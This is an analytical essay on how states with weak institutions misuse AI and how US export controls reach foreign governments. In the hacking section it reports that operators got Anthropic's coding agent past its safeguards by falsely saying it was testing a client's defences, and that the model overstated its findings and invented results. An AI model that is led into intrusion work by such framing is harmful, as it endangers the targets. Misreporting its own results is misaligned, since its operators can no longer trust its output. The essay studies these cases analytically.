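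Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019), in *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents*, reported that six Ugandan intelligence officers spent days trying to break into the WhatsApp and Skype communications of the opposition politician Bobi Wine. They could not make their spyware work, so they asked Huawei employees who worked in their offices for help. In Zambia, Huawei technicians allegedly helped the government intercept the communications of opposition bloggers, whom police then tracked and arrested. The reporters relied on security officials who said they had worked with the technicians. Huawei and both governments deny the account, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019).

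If the officials told the truth, Uganda overcame its shortage of experts by borrowing a vendor's staff. AI had no part in it. Governments can also buy such help from many countries. DW reports that Ethiopia acquired spyware from the British-based Gamma Group in 2013, and that researchers found traces of the Israeli spyware Pegasus in seven African countries. Without access to AI, these governments would still have other ways to spy on opponents.

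Gagliardone (2020) disputes the wider claim that Chinese technology makes African governments more authoritarian. He finds that receiving more Chinese finance for communications did not make countries more authoritarian, although he accepts that some governments abused the systems. This is compatible with the Ugandan evidence, because a camera network can make an existing crackdown more efficient without making a tolerant government repressive.

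Many of these systems do not seem to work well for their official purpose. The IDS researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce overall crime or terrorism. In Nairobi, Huawei connected 1,800 high-definition cameras to a command centre that supports more than 9,000 police officers, and it claimed that crime fell by 46 percent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas covered. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* says the real benefits are hard to establish because data is lacking. Jili adds that officials rarely stop because of such failures and instead treat them as a reason to buy more technology.

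Weak institutions probably hinder the legitimate use of cameras more than the abusive use, so a system that does little against crime can still be useful for repression. To convict a robber, the police have to identify a stranger, preserve the evidence and bring the case before a functioning court, whereas they already know an opposition leader's face and may not care whether a judge would accept the footage.

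Surveillance can also deter people even if it barely works. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026) reports on interviews with Ugandans who protested against the East African Crude Oil Pipeline (EACOP), all of whom assumed that the state was watching them extensively. One had changed phones three times after hearing strange noises on the line. Such noises are poor evidence of a tapped phone, so the interviews cannot establish what the state was doing. But the protester still paid for the new phones, and others could not afford to replace theirs.

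General-purpose chatbots can help to build surveillance tools too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool. The users also drafted promotional material explaining how reports from the tool could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. The study's other examples are a Russian system that detects banned content and Iranian software that estimates public opinion. All three countries have experienced security services, so these examples provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could make up for not having one.

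### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI makes the writing and translation cheaper, but the largest known operations still use many people.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports indicated a campaign with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. Its targets were critics of the government in China and abroad. The user once asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead without it.

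Limited-capacity states appear in these reports mostly as targets. In one case, a user who was probably in Russia wrote articles and social media posts about African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Real African news websites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name and no credible evidence that he exists. The Facebook pages had few followers (one had about 3,000), so the operation reached more people through news websites whose editors didn't check the author.

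In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* reported two further cases. In one, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, Russian operators ran a fake research organisation aimed at Latin America. They hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI rated the operation's impact five out of six, its highest rating so far, because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result. The operators' own records are less reliable, because they used ChatGPT to look for incidents they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

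The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a hired company. Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* quotes OpenAI as saying that the Iranian and Russian operations both resembled sophisticated ones from before the AI era, with AI making some of the work easier.

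Other companies' reports name much the same states. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* counted more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create false content, over twice as many as a year earlier. The states of concern were Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The increase probably reflects more use of AI but may also reflect more searching by Microsoft.

A government without its own propagandists could hire a commercial operator. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes people in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere who posted in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A commercial operator did the Pakistani part of the work, under instructions that each fake account post twenty times a day. Typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions, which shows that paying for a lot of AI-written text doesn't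 guarantee an audience.

A batch of AI-generated posts by another Russian network supports the same conclusion. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. A government that already controls national television and popular social media pages has an audience for AI-written propaganda, while a new rebel group usually has to build one.

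### Weapons in Libya and Sudan

The most famous case of an AI weapon in a weak state is often misdescribed. In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020 between the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli and the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones had pursued and attacked Haftar's retreating forces. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that it called a lethal autonomous weapon. It described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

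The panel gave strong evidence that the Kargu-2 drone was in Libya, in breach of the UN arms embargo, and described what the drone could do. It did not identify a death caused by a Kargu-2, or show that any particular attack took place without a human choosing the target. Some journalists still reported the case as the first time a machine had decided on its own to kill a person. The manufacturer says that an operator has to approve an attack.

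The evidence from Sudan concerns the supply of weapons. In January 2024, the UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan reported that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army, had used armed drones and other heavy weapons since mid-2023. The panel found credible the accusations that the United Arab Emirates was sending the group military supplies through Chad. The Emirates denies this. The panel did not show that AI selected the drones' targets, and a person can fly an armed drone by remote control without AI.

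Both cases show that advanced weapons reach wars in weak states despite embargoes, but neither has much to do with frontier models. Software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image can be small enough to run on the drone itself, so refusing to sell access to the best chatbots would not affect it.

### Crime from territory that the state does not police

In parts of Southeast Asia, criminal groups run online fraud from guarded compounds, often using trafficked workers held by force. The UN human rights office reported in August 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held this way. These figures are estimates because nobody can count the people inside the compounds.

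The UN's numbers describe the industry but not its use of AI. The best evidence of that use is OpenAI's February 2026 report, which covers two networks very probably based in Cambodia.

The first network targeted Indonesian men with a false dating agency. Its paid social media advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human workers then took over on Telegram, where a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers' managers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay.

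The second network offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. It posed as at least six law firms and an FBI complaints office, and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association cards for its invented lawyers. It mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims.

The first network's messages suggest that it dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The evidence that AI helped the criminals is stronger than the evidence of how much harm they did. It gave them fluent Indonesian and English, which they would otherwise have needed from their workers. They still needed advertisements, bank accounts, staff and a place to work where the police would leave them alone.

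Weak policing therefore helped the scammers. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether the Cambodian authorities were unable or unwilling to act. This matters because training and equipment would help only if the police wanted to close the compounds. OpenAI could ban the accounts without police help, but it could not free the people held in the compounds.

### Hacking

The strongest evidence of AI doing skilled work for a state comes from GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers built software to direct Anthropic's coding agent and falsely told the model that it was testing a client's defences. The model then scouted networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from one machine to another and sorted the stolen data. Humans stepped in at only a few decision points, and Anthropic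 estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

That percentage is one company's estimate, and it covers only tactical work, which presumably excludes building the software and choosing the targets. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China has many trained hackers, so the case shows what is possible with AI but is not an example of misuse by a weak state.

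Google described a different method in its *AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025. Hackers from Russian military intelligence used malware against Ukraine that prompted a language model during the attack to write commands for the victim's computer. They used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through a hosting service. Russia also has expert hackers, but in this case they chose a model whose developer could not cut them off.

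Of the states in these reports, North Korea comes closest to being a weak one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described North Koreans who used its Claude models to get and do remote programming jobs at American companies, earning money for their government. Some of them could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without the model. The regime had previously trained such workers for years, which limited how many it could send.

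### Does AI replace missing experts?

One side of the main dispute holds that a shortage of experts kept weak states from more ambitious misuse, and that AI removes that shortage. The North Korean case is good evidence for this, because a government that once had to train people for years could use people with much less training. GTG-1002 also supports this view, since a few operators supervised work that would earlier have taken a team.

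Low cost is another reason to think weak capacity may not limit misuse. Each attempt by a model on the simulated company network of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) costs about £65, so even a poor government could pay for hundreds of attempts for the price of one foreign consultant. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public models have also improved quickly, going in eighteen months from almost no progress on this network to completing more than half of the attack.

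But £65 is the cost of one attempt, and none of those models finished the attack. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each success would cost £650 in model fees, which is still very little. Kimi K3 has already reached that success rate on a different simulated network. The NCSC found that the models' activity tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so each failed attempt could warn a real target that was watching its network.

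Others argue that misuse still requires data, money, organisation and working equipment. GTG-1002 supports their view too, because the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work. Someone who can't tell a real password from an invented one will waste time or give the attack away. Checking is easier than doing the whole job, but it still takes some skill.

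Physical work seems harder for AI to replace than programming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the group without it.

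The trial is evidence against a large effect, at least for the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Later models are far more capable, and people may also have learned to use them better. Still, a novice with an excellent adviser has to handle the cells without contaminating them, and advice alone won't solve the problems of a state laboratory with frequent power cuts and no spare parts.

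A lack of data limits surveillance in a similar way. Face-recognition software can only name someone if it has a photograph with that person's name attached. A state that has never registered much of its population can therefore identify fewer people, but it can still look for the few hundred activists whose photographs the police already have.

The first side is right that AI can replace some of a state's scarcest people, especially programmers, translators and junior hackers, though it doesn't replace the state itself, as the second side argues. Weak states with one well-run security service are likely to gain most, because such a service already has money, targets and people who can check the results. A government without one gains less from a model alone, but it may be able to hire a vendor or contractor to supply the rest.

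AI hacking probably still threatens the weakest states more from outside than from within, because the campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

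## Can US law bind a foreign government?

US law can bind a foreign government only indirectly. The United States cannot give orders to a foreign ministry in its own country, but it can forbid American companies to supply the ministry, apply the same rule to foreign companies that handle American goods or technology, and refuse to approve a sale until the ministry promises to use the goods in a certain way. A government that breaks its promise can lose its supply, and companies that knowingly help it can face heavy fines.

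These powers work best against a government that needs a continuing supply of American goods or services, and are much weaker against one that already has what it wants.

### What the main statute covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military or police uses. Other statutes cover weapons and nuclear materials (Fergusson and Kerr 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and licences.

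The Act's text in the U.S. Code (2018) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". An in-country transfer includes a change of end use or end user. Suppose a health ministry imports servers under a licence that covers only the analysis of X-rays. It could need a new licence to lend them to the secret police (a new end user) or to track patients who joined a protest (a new end use), even if the servers stay in the country.

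An export can also happen entirely within the United States. Under the Act, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident or has another protected status. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence to show certain design files to a Kenyan engineer on a work visa. The rule doesn't stop the engineer from using the finished chip.

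Many items subject to the EAR need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that whether a licence is needed depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. Published software is generally outside the regulations, so they do little to restrict an open-weight model once its developer has released it.

### When foreign-made goods count

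American goods stay under the EAR wherever they go. A dealer in Dubai who wants to resell an American server to a buyer in Sudan may need a US licence, even though no American takes part in the sale. Goods made abroad can also come under the EAR, usually through one of two rules.

The de minimis rule concerns foreign products that contain American parts. Suppose a Turkish company builds a camera-control system worth $200,000 that contains $40,000 of controlled US parts, or 20 percent of its value. The limit on US content is 25 percent for most destinations, so this rule would not bring a sale to Kenya under the EAR. The limit falls to 10 percent for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea, so a sale there would need US permission.

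The limit is zero for some products, such as those that contain certain American military components and are going to an arms-embargoed country in Country Group D:5. BIS removed Cambodia from that group in February 2026, after the White House had lifted the embargo, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Amends the EAR to Remove Arms Embargo Designation on Cambodia* (2026). Scam networks were very probably still operating in Cambodia, so removal from D:5 is weak evidence of how well a country polices its territory.

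The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods with no American parts, because it covers products based on how they were made. A foreign product can qualify if it comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment comes directly from such technology or software. The product must also be going to a particular country or involve a particular buyer, and these conditions differ between versions of the rule.

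In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a version aimed at Huawei. If a factory in Taiwan uses American-designed equipment to make a chip for a Huawei camera, it may need a US licence to supply the chip, even if Huawei plans to sell the camera to the police in Uganda. The rule puts pressure on the factory and on Huawei but does not order the Ugandan police to do anything. Congress wrote another version, effective in July 2024, for certain foreign-made goods bound for Iran. BIS notes in its implementing rule that the sponsors were worried about drones and other weapons.

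CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes a December 2024 expansion of this rule to cover certain chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip. Chips made with American machines counted as US-origin, so CSIS concluded that the definition covered effectively every chip in the world. South Korean companies could therefore need American permission to sell Korean equipment from Korea.

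### Naming a buyer, publicly or privately

The Entity List names foreign companies, people and government institutions that exporters may not supply without a licence. It can therefore include a police force as well as its suppliers. In October 2019, BIS listed the public security bureau of Xinjiang in western China, along with subordinate police bodies and several surveillance companies, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

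In a more recent case concerning diversion, BIS listed Megaspeed on 24 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia that faces allegations of diverting chips to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*. The listing came in the same month as new BIS rules for chip exporters.

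Companies can get off the Entity List by changing their behaviour. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) describes a company in China that BIS removed partly because it had promised to improve its export compliance. Other decisions depend on diplomacy. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reported in June that a US interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A government that wants to avoid a listing may therefore do better by having something Washington needs than by improving its conduct.

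Front companies are another weakness. In 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties hold a combined stake of 50 percent or more. But BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, in line with a trade truce with China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). For now, a listed interior ministry could try ordering through an unlisted company that it owns. An exporter that knew the ministry was the real end user would still need a licence.

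BIS can also act without publishing anything, by telling a particular company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Under the EAR, a senior official can give this notice orally for foreign-made products, provided that a written version follows within two working days.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, often before issuing a public rule. It also identifies the 2018 Act as the most likely legal basis for the June 2026 directive that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

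Secrecy lets BIS move quickly and avoids alerting smugglers, but it is a poor way to influence a government. A ministry whose delivery stops without explanation can't tell what it would have to change to get the goods.

### What happens when a ministry breaks a condition

If an interior ministry buys AI servers under a licence that forbids their use against political opponents, and then uses them to identify protesters, the ministry itself may formally have broken US law. The Act allows BIS to place licence conditions on foreign persons, and it defines a "person" to include a government or government agency.

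Punishing the ministry is harder, because foreign states have broad immunity in American courts and US agents cannot enter a police headquarters abroad without permission. But BIS can suspend or revoke the licence, refuse new ones and put the ministry on the Entity List. These measures could cut off spare parts, replacement servers and controlled software.

The suppliers are easier to punish. The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $5 million sale, the fine could reach $10 million. Someone who breaks the law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. It is also an offence to finance or service an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred, so a maintenance company that learned what the ministry was doing would have good reason to stop work.

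Losing US supply can force a company to stop operating. In April 2018, BIS cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE for breaking the terms of an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within about a month, ZTE had stopped its main operations because it could not replace its American components. To get them back, it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. A ministry that already has working servers is less exposed than a manufacturer that needs new chips every week, because the servers would keep running until they broke down.

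BIS also has to find out about the violation. It can inspect goods after delivery, but in practice it needs the host government's cooperation. In October 2022 it announced a policy for pressing governments that block these inspections. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company it wanted to check on a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days it would begin moving the company to the Entity List. This threat is most useful when the government cares about the company's trade. If the buyer is the secret police, the government may prefer to give up the trade rather than allow a check.

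### Why other governments object

International law separates the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The court left states much freer to make rules about conduct abroad. Most governments now accept such rules if there is a real link to the country making them, such as the nationality of the person concerned, a substantial effect inside that country or a threat to its security.

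US rules for exporters in Texas easily meet this test. Rules for a factory in Taiwan are more controversial, because its only link to the United States may be the technology it uses. Defenders say that a company that chooses American technology accepts the conditions attached to it, and that the United States may protect its own security. The first argument is weaker when the conditions change after the purchase. A factory that bought an American machine in 2015 could hardly have agreed to a rule that BIS wrote in 2020.

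The same dispute arose in June 1982, when the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to European subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that the measures broke international law and that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts anyway, and the United States withdrew the measures in November.

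Some governments have since passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The European Union's 1996 regulation covers specific American sanctions, mostly on Cuba and Iran. European courts may not enforce US judgments based on those sanctions, and companies can sue to recover their losses. But the regulation does not list the EAR, so it does not prevent a Dutch company from following US chip controls. China's 2021 rules are more flexible because the commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with a foreign law case by case.

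A company caught between two such laws has to break one of them. Complying with the EAR does not release anyone from obligations under foreign law. In practice, companies usually obey the country with the larger market. Many European companies left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, although the EU had told them not to comply. A small state with weak courts could pass a blocking statute too, but few foreign suppliers would risk their American business to obey it.

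### Why the United States needs its allies

A US ban achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The 2018 Act states that controls are most effective when several countries apply them together, and that controls by the United States alone generally work less well on items widely available from foreign sources.

Chip-making is the best-known example. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, it asked both countries for similar controls. Both announced controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Netherlands' in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. According to CSIS, China's imports of chip-making equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022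 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Part of the delay may have been political, since both governments eventually acted under laws they already had. But their legal powers are also narrower than those of the United States. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that none had publicly used end-user controls against Chinese AI and chip companies the way the United States had. Allies' controls mostly follow the supplier groups' lists. Adding an item to the main dual-use list requires unanimity, including Russia's vote, and can take up to three years.

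CSIS studied controls on China, but its findings suggest that allies would differ even more over a repressive police force in a weak state. EU members can restrict unlisted goods on human-rights grounds, so a European government could block the sale of a surveillance system that it expected the police to abuse. Japan's list of restricted end users covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, so it would not obviously cover a police force that spies on opposition politicians.

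Companies can also avoid a single country's controls by moving production. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korea. Some Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no rule covering foreign production. An AI vendor could similarly move its hosting or assembly to a country with looser rules.

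### Supply in return for inspection

In two older fields, buyers formally agree to obligations before the United States supplies them. The differences from an ordinary dual-use licence are considerable:

| | Dual-use licence | Civil nuclear cooperation | Government arms sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Usually the importer or end user | The government, in a formal agreement | The government, in the sale contract |
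| Who inspects | BIS officers, with the host's cooperation | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | US defence officials |
| Main penalty for a breach | Loss of licences, Entity List | End of cooperation, and a US right to demand the materials back | Suspension of sales |

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies generally cannot export a reactor or its fuel until the other government has signed a cooperation agreement. A country without nuclear weapons has to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. It also promises not to transfer, enrich or reprocess supplied materials without American consent. If the country tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

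The United Arab Emirates went further in its 2009 agreement by giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. It then bought its reactors from South Korea, but they relied partly on American technology and parts, so the Emirates still needed good terms with Washington. The agreement gave it a large and lasting benefit that it could not easily have obtained otherwise.

A foreign government that buys weapons through the Pentagon also agrees to let US officials inspect them, to use them only for approved purposes, and not to transfer them without permission. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles, the officials check serial numbers against an inventory. The State Department runs a separate programme to check weapons that American companies sell directly.

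An inspection can account for every item and still miss misuse. In August 2018, Guatemala's government sent jeeps to the offices of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, in what looked like an attempt to intimidate its investigators. The United States had provided the jeeps to fight drug trafficking and secure the borders. An inspector who counted them in their garage the next morning would not have detected the misuse.

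Inspectors could count AI servers, but a server that analyses X-rays looks exactly like one that identifies protesters. An agreement on AI would therefore have to give inspectors access to records of how the servers are used, which a government is much less likely to grant for its security services than for its hospitals.

Consent removes most of the legal objections to extraterritorial control, because the state has agreed to the conditions, and it gives inspectors permission to enter. But it works only if the buyer wants the goods enough to accept the terms and cannot get similar goods without them, and open-weight models and Chinese suppliers make that less likely. A government with little control over its own police may also sign in good faith and then fail to comply.

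### Controls aimed at abuse

The 2018 Act includes the protection of human rights among its purposes, so BIS can restrict a product because of how governments use it, even if the seller is from a friendly country. The best-known example is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone spyware, which BIS added to the Entity List in November 2021. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) announced this listing and those of three other companies, from Israel, Singapore and Russia.

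The department had determined that the two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, supplied spyware to foreign governments that misused it. The United States also said it was not acting against the countries where the companies were based, according to JNS's *US blacklists Israeli cyber-surveillance companies NSO Group and Candiru*. Israel is a close US ally, so rivalry is a poor explanation for the decision.

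Critics quoted in TRT World's *US adds Israeli spyware company NSO Group to trade blacklist* said that products like Pegasus let even cash-strapped authoritarian governments buy surveillance powers they could not build themselves. NSO said it exported to 45 countries. The US listing made American technology harder for NSO to obtain, since BIS would normally refuse licence applications, but it didn't forbid any of those countries to use Pegasus or buy more of it.

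Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the listing had significantly damaged NSO's finances, and that the Trump administration did not plan to seek NSO's removal from the Entity List despite the company's lobbying in Washington. There is less evidence that governments spied on fewer people as a result. They could turn to other vendors, such as Intellexa, whose Predator spyware was at the centre of a surveillance scandal in Greece. BIS also listed four companies linked to Intellexa and its partner Cytrox (HSToday, *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*).

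In December 2025, the Treasury lifted its financial sanctions on three people it had tied to Intellexa. A US official said they had shown that they were distancing themselves from the company, according to Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, stayed under sanctions, and the Treasury's decision did not remove the companies from BIS's list. Techdirt reported that in September 2026 some members of Congress asked BIS to list Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire firm, as well.

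Listing vendors one at a time is slow, and a new vendor can appear under another name. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) proposed a broader approach that would restrict the users themselves. A new category of "foreign-security end users" would include police forces and other bodies with the power to arrest, detain or monitor people. Americans would also need permission to provide certain kinds of support to them. The proposal would add two controls on facial-recognition technology for systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024).

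Congress had already provided the legal authority in December 2022, when it amended the Act to cover Americans' support for foreign security services as well as military intelligence, according to a later edition of the U.S. Code. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the proposals were partly a response to that change. Public comments closed in September 2024, but a regulatory tracker still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's text as a proposed rule in February 2026.

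Even if BIS adopts the new end-user category unchanged, it will not cover some of the governments most relevant here. It would apply only to countries under US arms embargoes and a few others under broader US restrictions. Uganda, whose police confirmed using Huawei cameras to find people after protests, is not one of these countries, so only the separate controls on facial-recognition products could affect what its police buy.

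## What do US chip and computing controls cover now?

Current US chip controls aim mainly to keep large amounts of computing power away from Chinese companies. They make advanced chips very hard to buy for some states with limited capacity and barely affect others, such as Uganda. The effect on a country usually depends much more on whether it is under a US arms embargo or might let chips reach China than on what its government would do with the chips at home.

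The rules took their present form on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. This interim final rule took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. BIS now uses "super intelligence" where its earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term, but the rule still covers ordinary AI chips.

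### From three tiers to a shorter list

The previous system was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close US partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while Macau and the countries in Group D:5 could buy practically none. Every other country, including Kenya and Switzerland, was in the middle tier.

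A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double this cap by signing an arrangement to align its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the US. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* contrasts this with earlier controls, which simply restricted China and a few other countries. The new framework also covered where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them.

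The caps would have done little to prevent misuse by a weak state's own government. Kimi K3 can run on sixteen chips, so 50,000 chips could run more than 3,000 copies. But the tiers did give governments that wanted more chips a reason to improve their export controls.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies before that decision. But the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The Commerce Department withdrew a new draft rule in March 2026.

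One doubt concerned foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different part of the regulations, so some exporters wondered whether it had lapsed with the rest of that rule. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had not lapsed.

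US licence requirements for Chinese companies matter in Africa, where those companies lead in building digital infrastructure. A Chinese cloud company needs a US licence to put Nvidia's best chips in its own data centre in Nairobi, but a Kenyan company generally does not.

The November rule formally repealed the tiers and caps, together with the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

### Which countries need a licence to buy chips

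The controls cover the advanced processors used in AI data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, and the servers that contain them, usually including foreign-made ones. Every buyer in about 45 countries generally needs a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS treats applications very differently depending on the destination, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

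| Destination | Reason for the control | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Arms embargo, or the link to China | Normally refuses, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:4 | National security or missile concerns | Normally approves |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Risk of diversion | Decides case by case |
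| United Arab Emirates | A separate arrangement made in 2026 | Normally approves; approved recipients need no licence |
| Most other countries | None | No licence needed on the basis of destination alone |

Some close US partners that also appear in the D groups are exempt.

Fragile states that have long been in D:5 include Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Libya, Haiti and the Central African Republic. Others, such as Chad and Mali, have not been in it. Yemen has been in D:1 since 2020 but not in D:5, so an application to send chips there would start with a presumption of approval, despite the civil war. Separate American sanctions would still block sales to the Houthi movement, which controls much of the country.

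In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of weaker chips, such as the H200, to China and Macau case by case, provided that they met certain conditions. It argued that the change would preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI. The change did not apply to the other D:5 countries, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of buying an H200 than Somalia's health ministry does, even though China is the main target of the controls.

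The licence requirement for the five diversion-risk countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. In return, the exporter must file monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these must name the parties and their ultimate parents, and give the product, quantity, computing power and final destination. The reports help BIS see where the chips were meant to go, but cannot prove they are still there a year later.

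The United Arab Emirates has better terms. In July 2026, BIS approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips and servers without a licence. It linked the approval to a cooperation framework under which the Emirates had promised matching investments in American data centres. The approval covers a shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. The deal went ahead despite accusations that the Emirates supplied a paramilitary group in Sudan, which it denies. The terms seem to depend at least as much on investment and diplomacy as on how the Emirates might use AI.

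### Renting chips in another country

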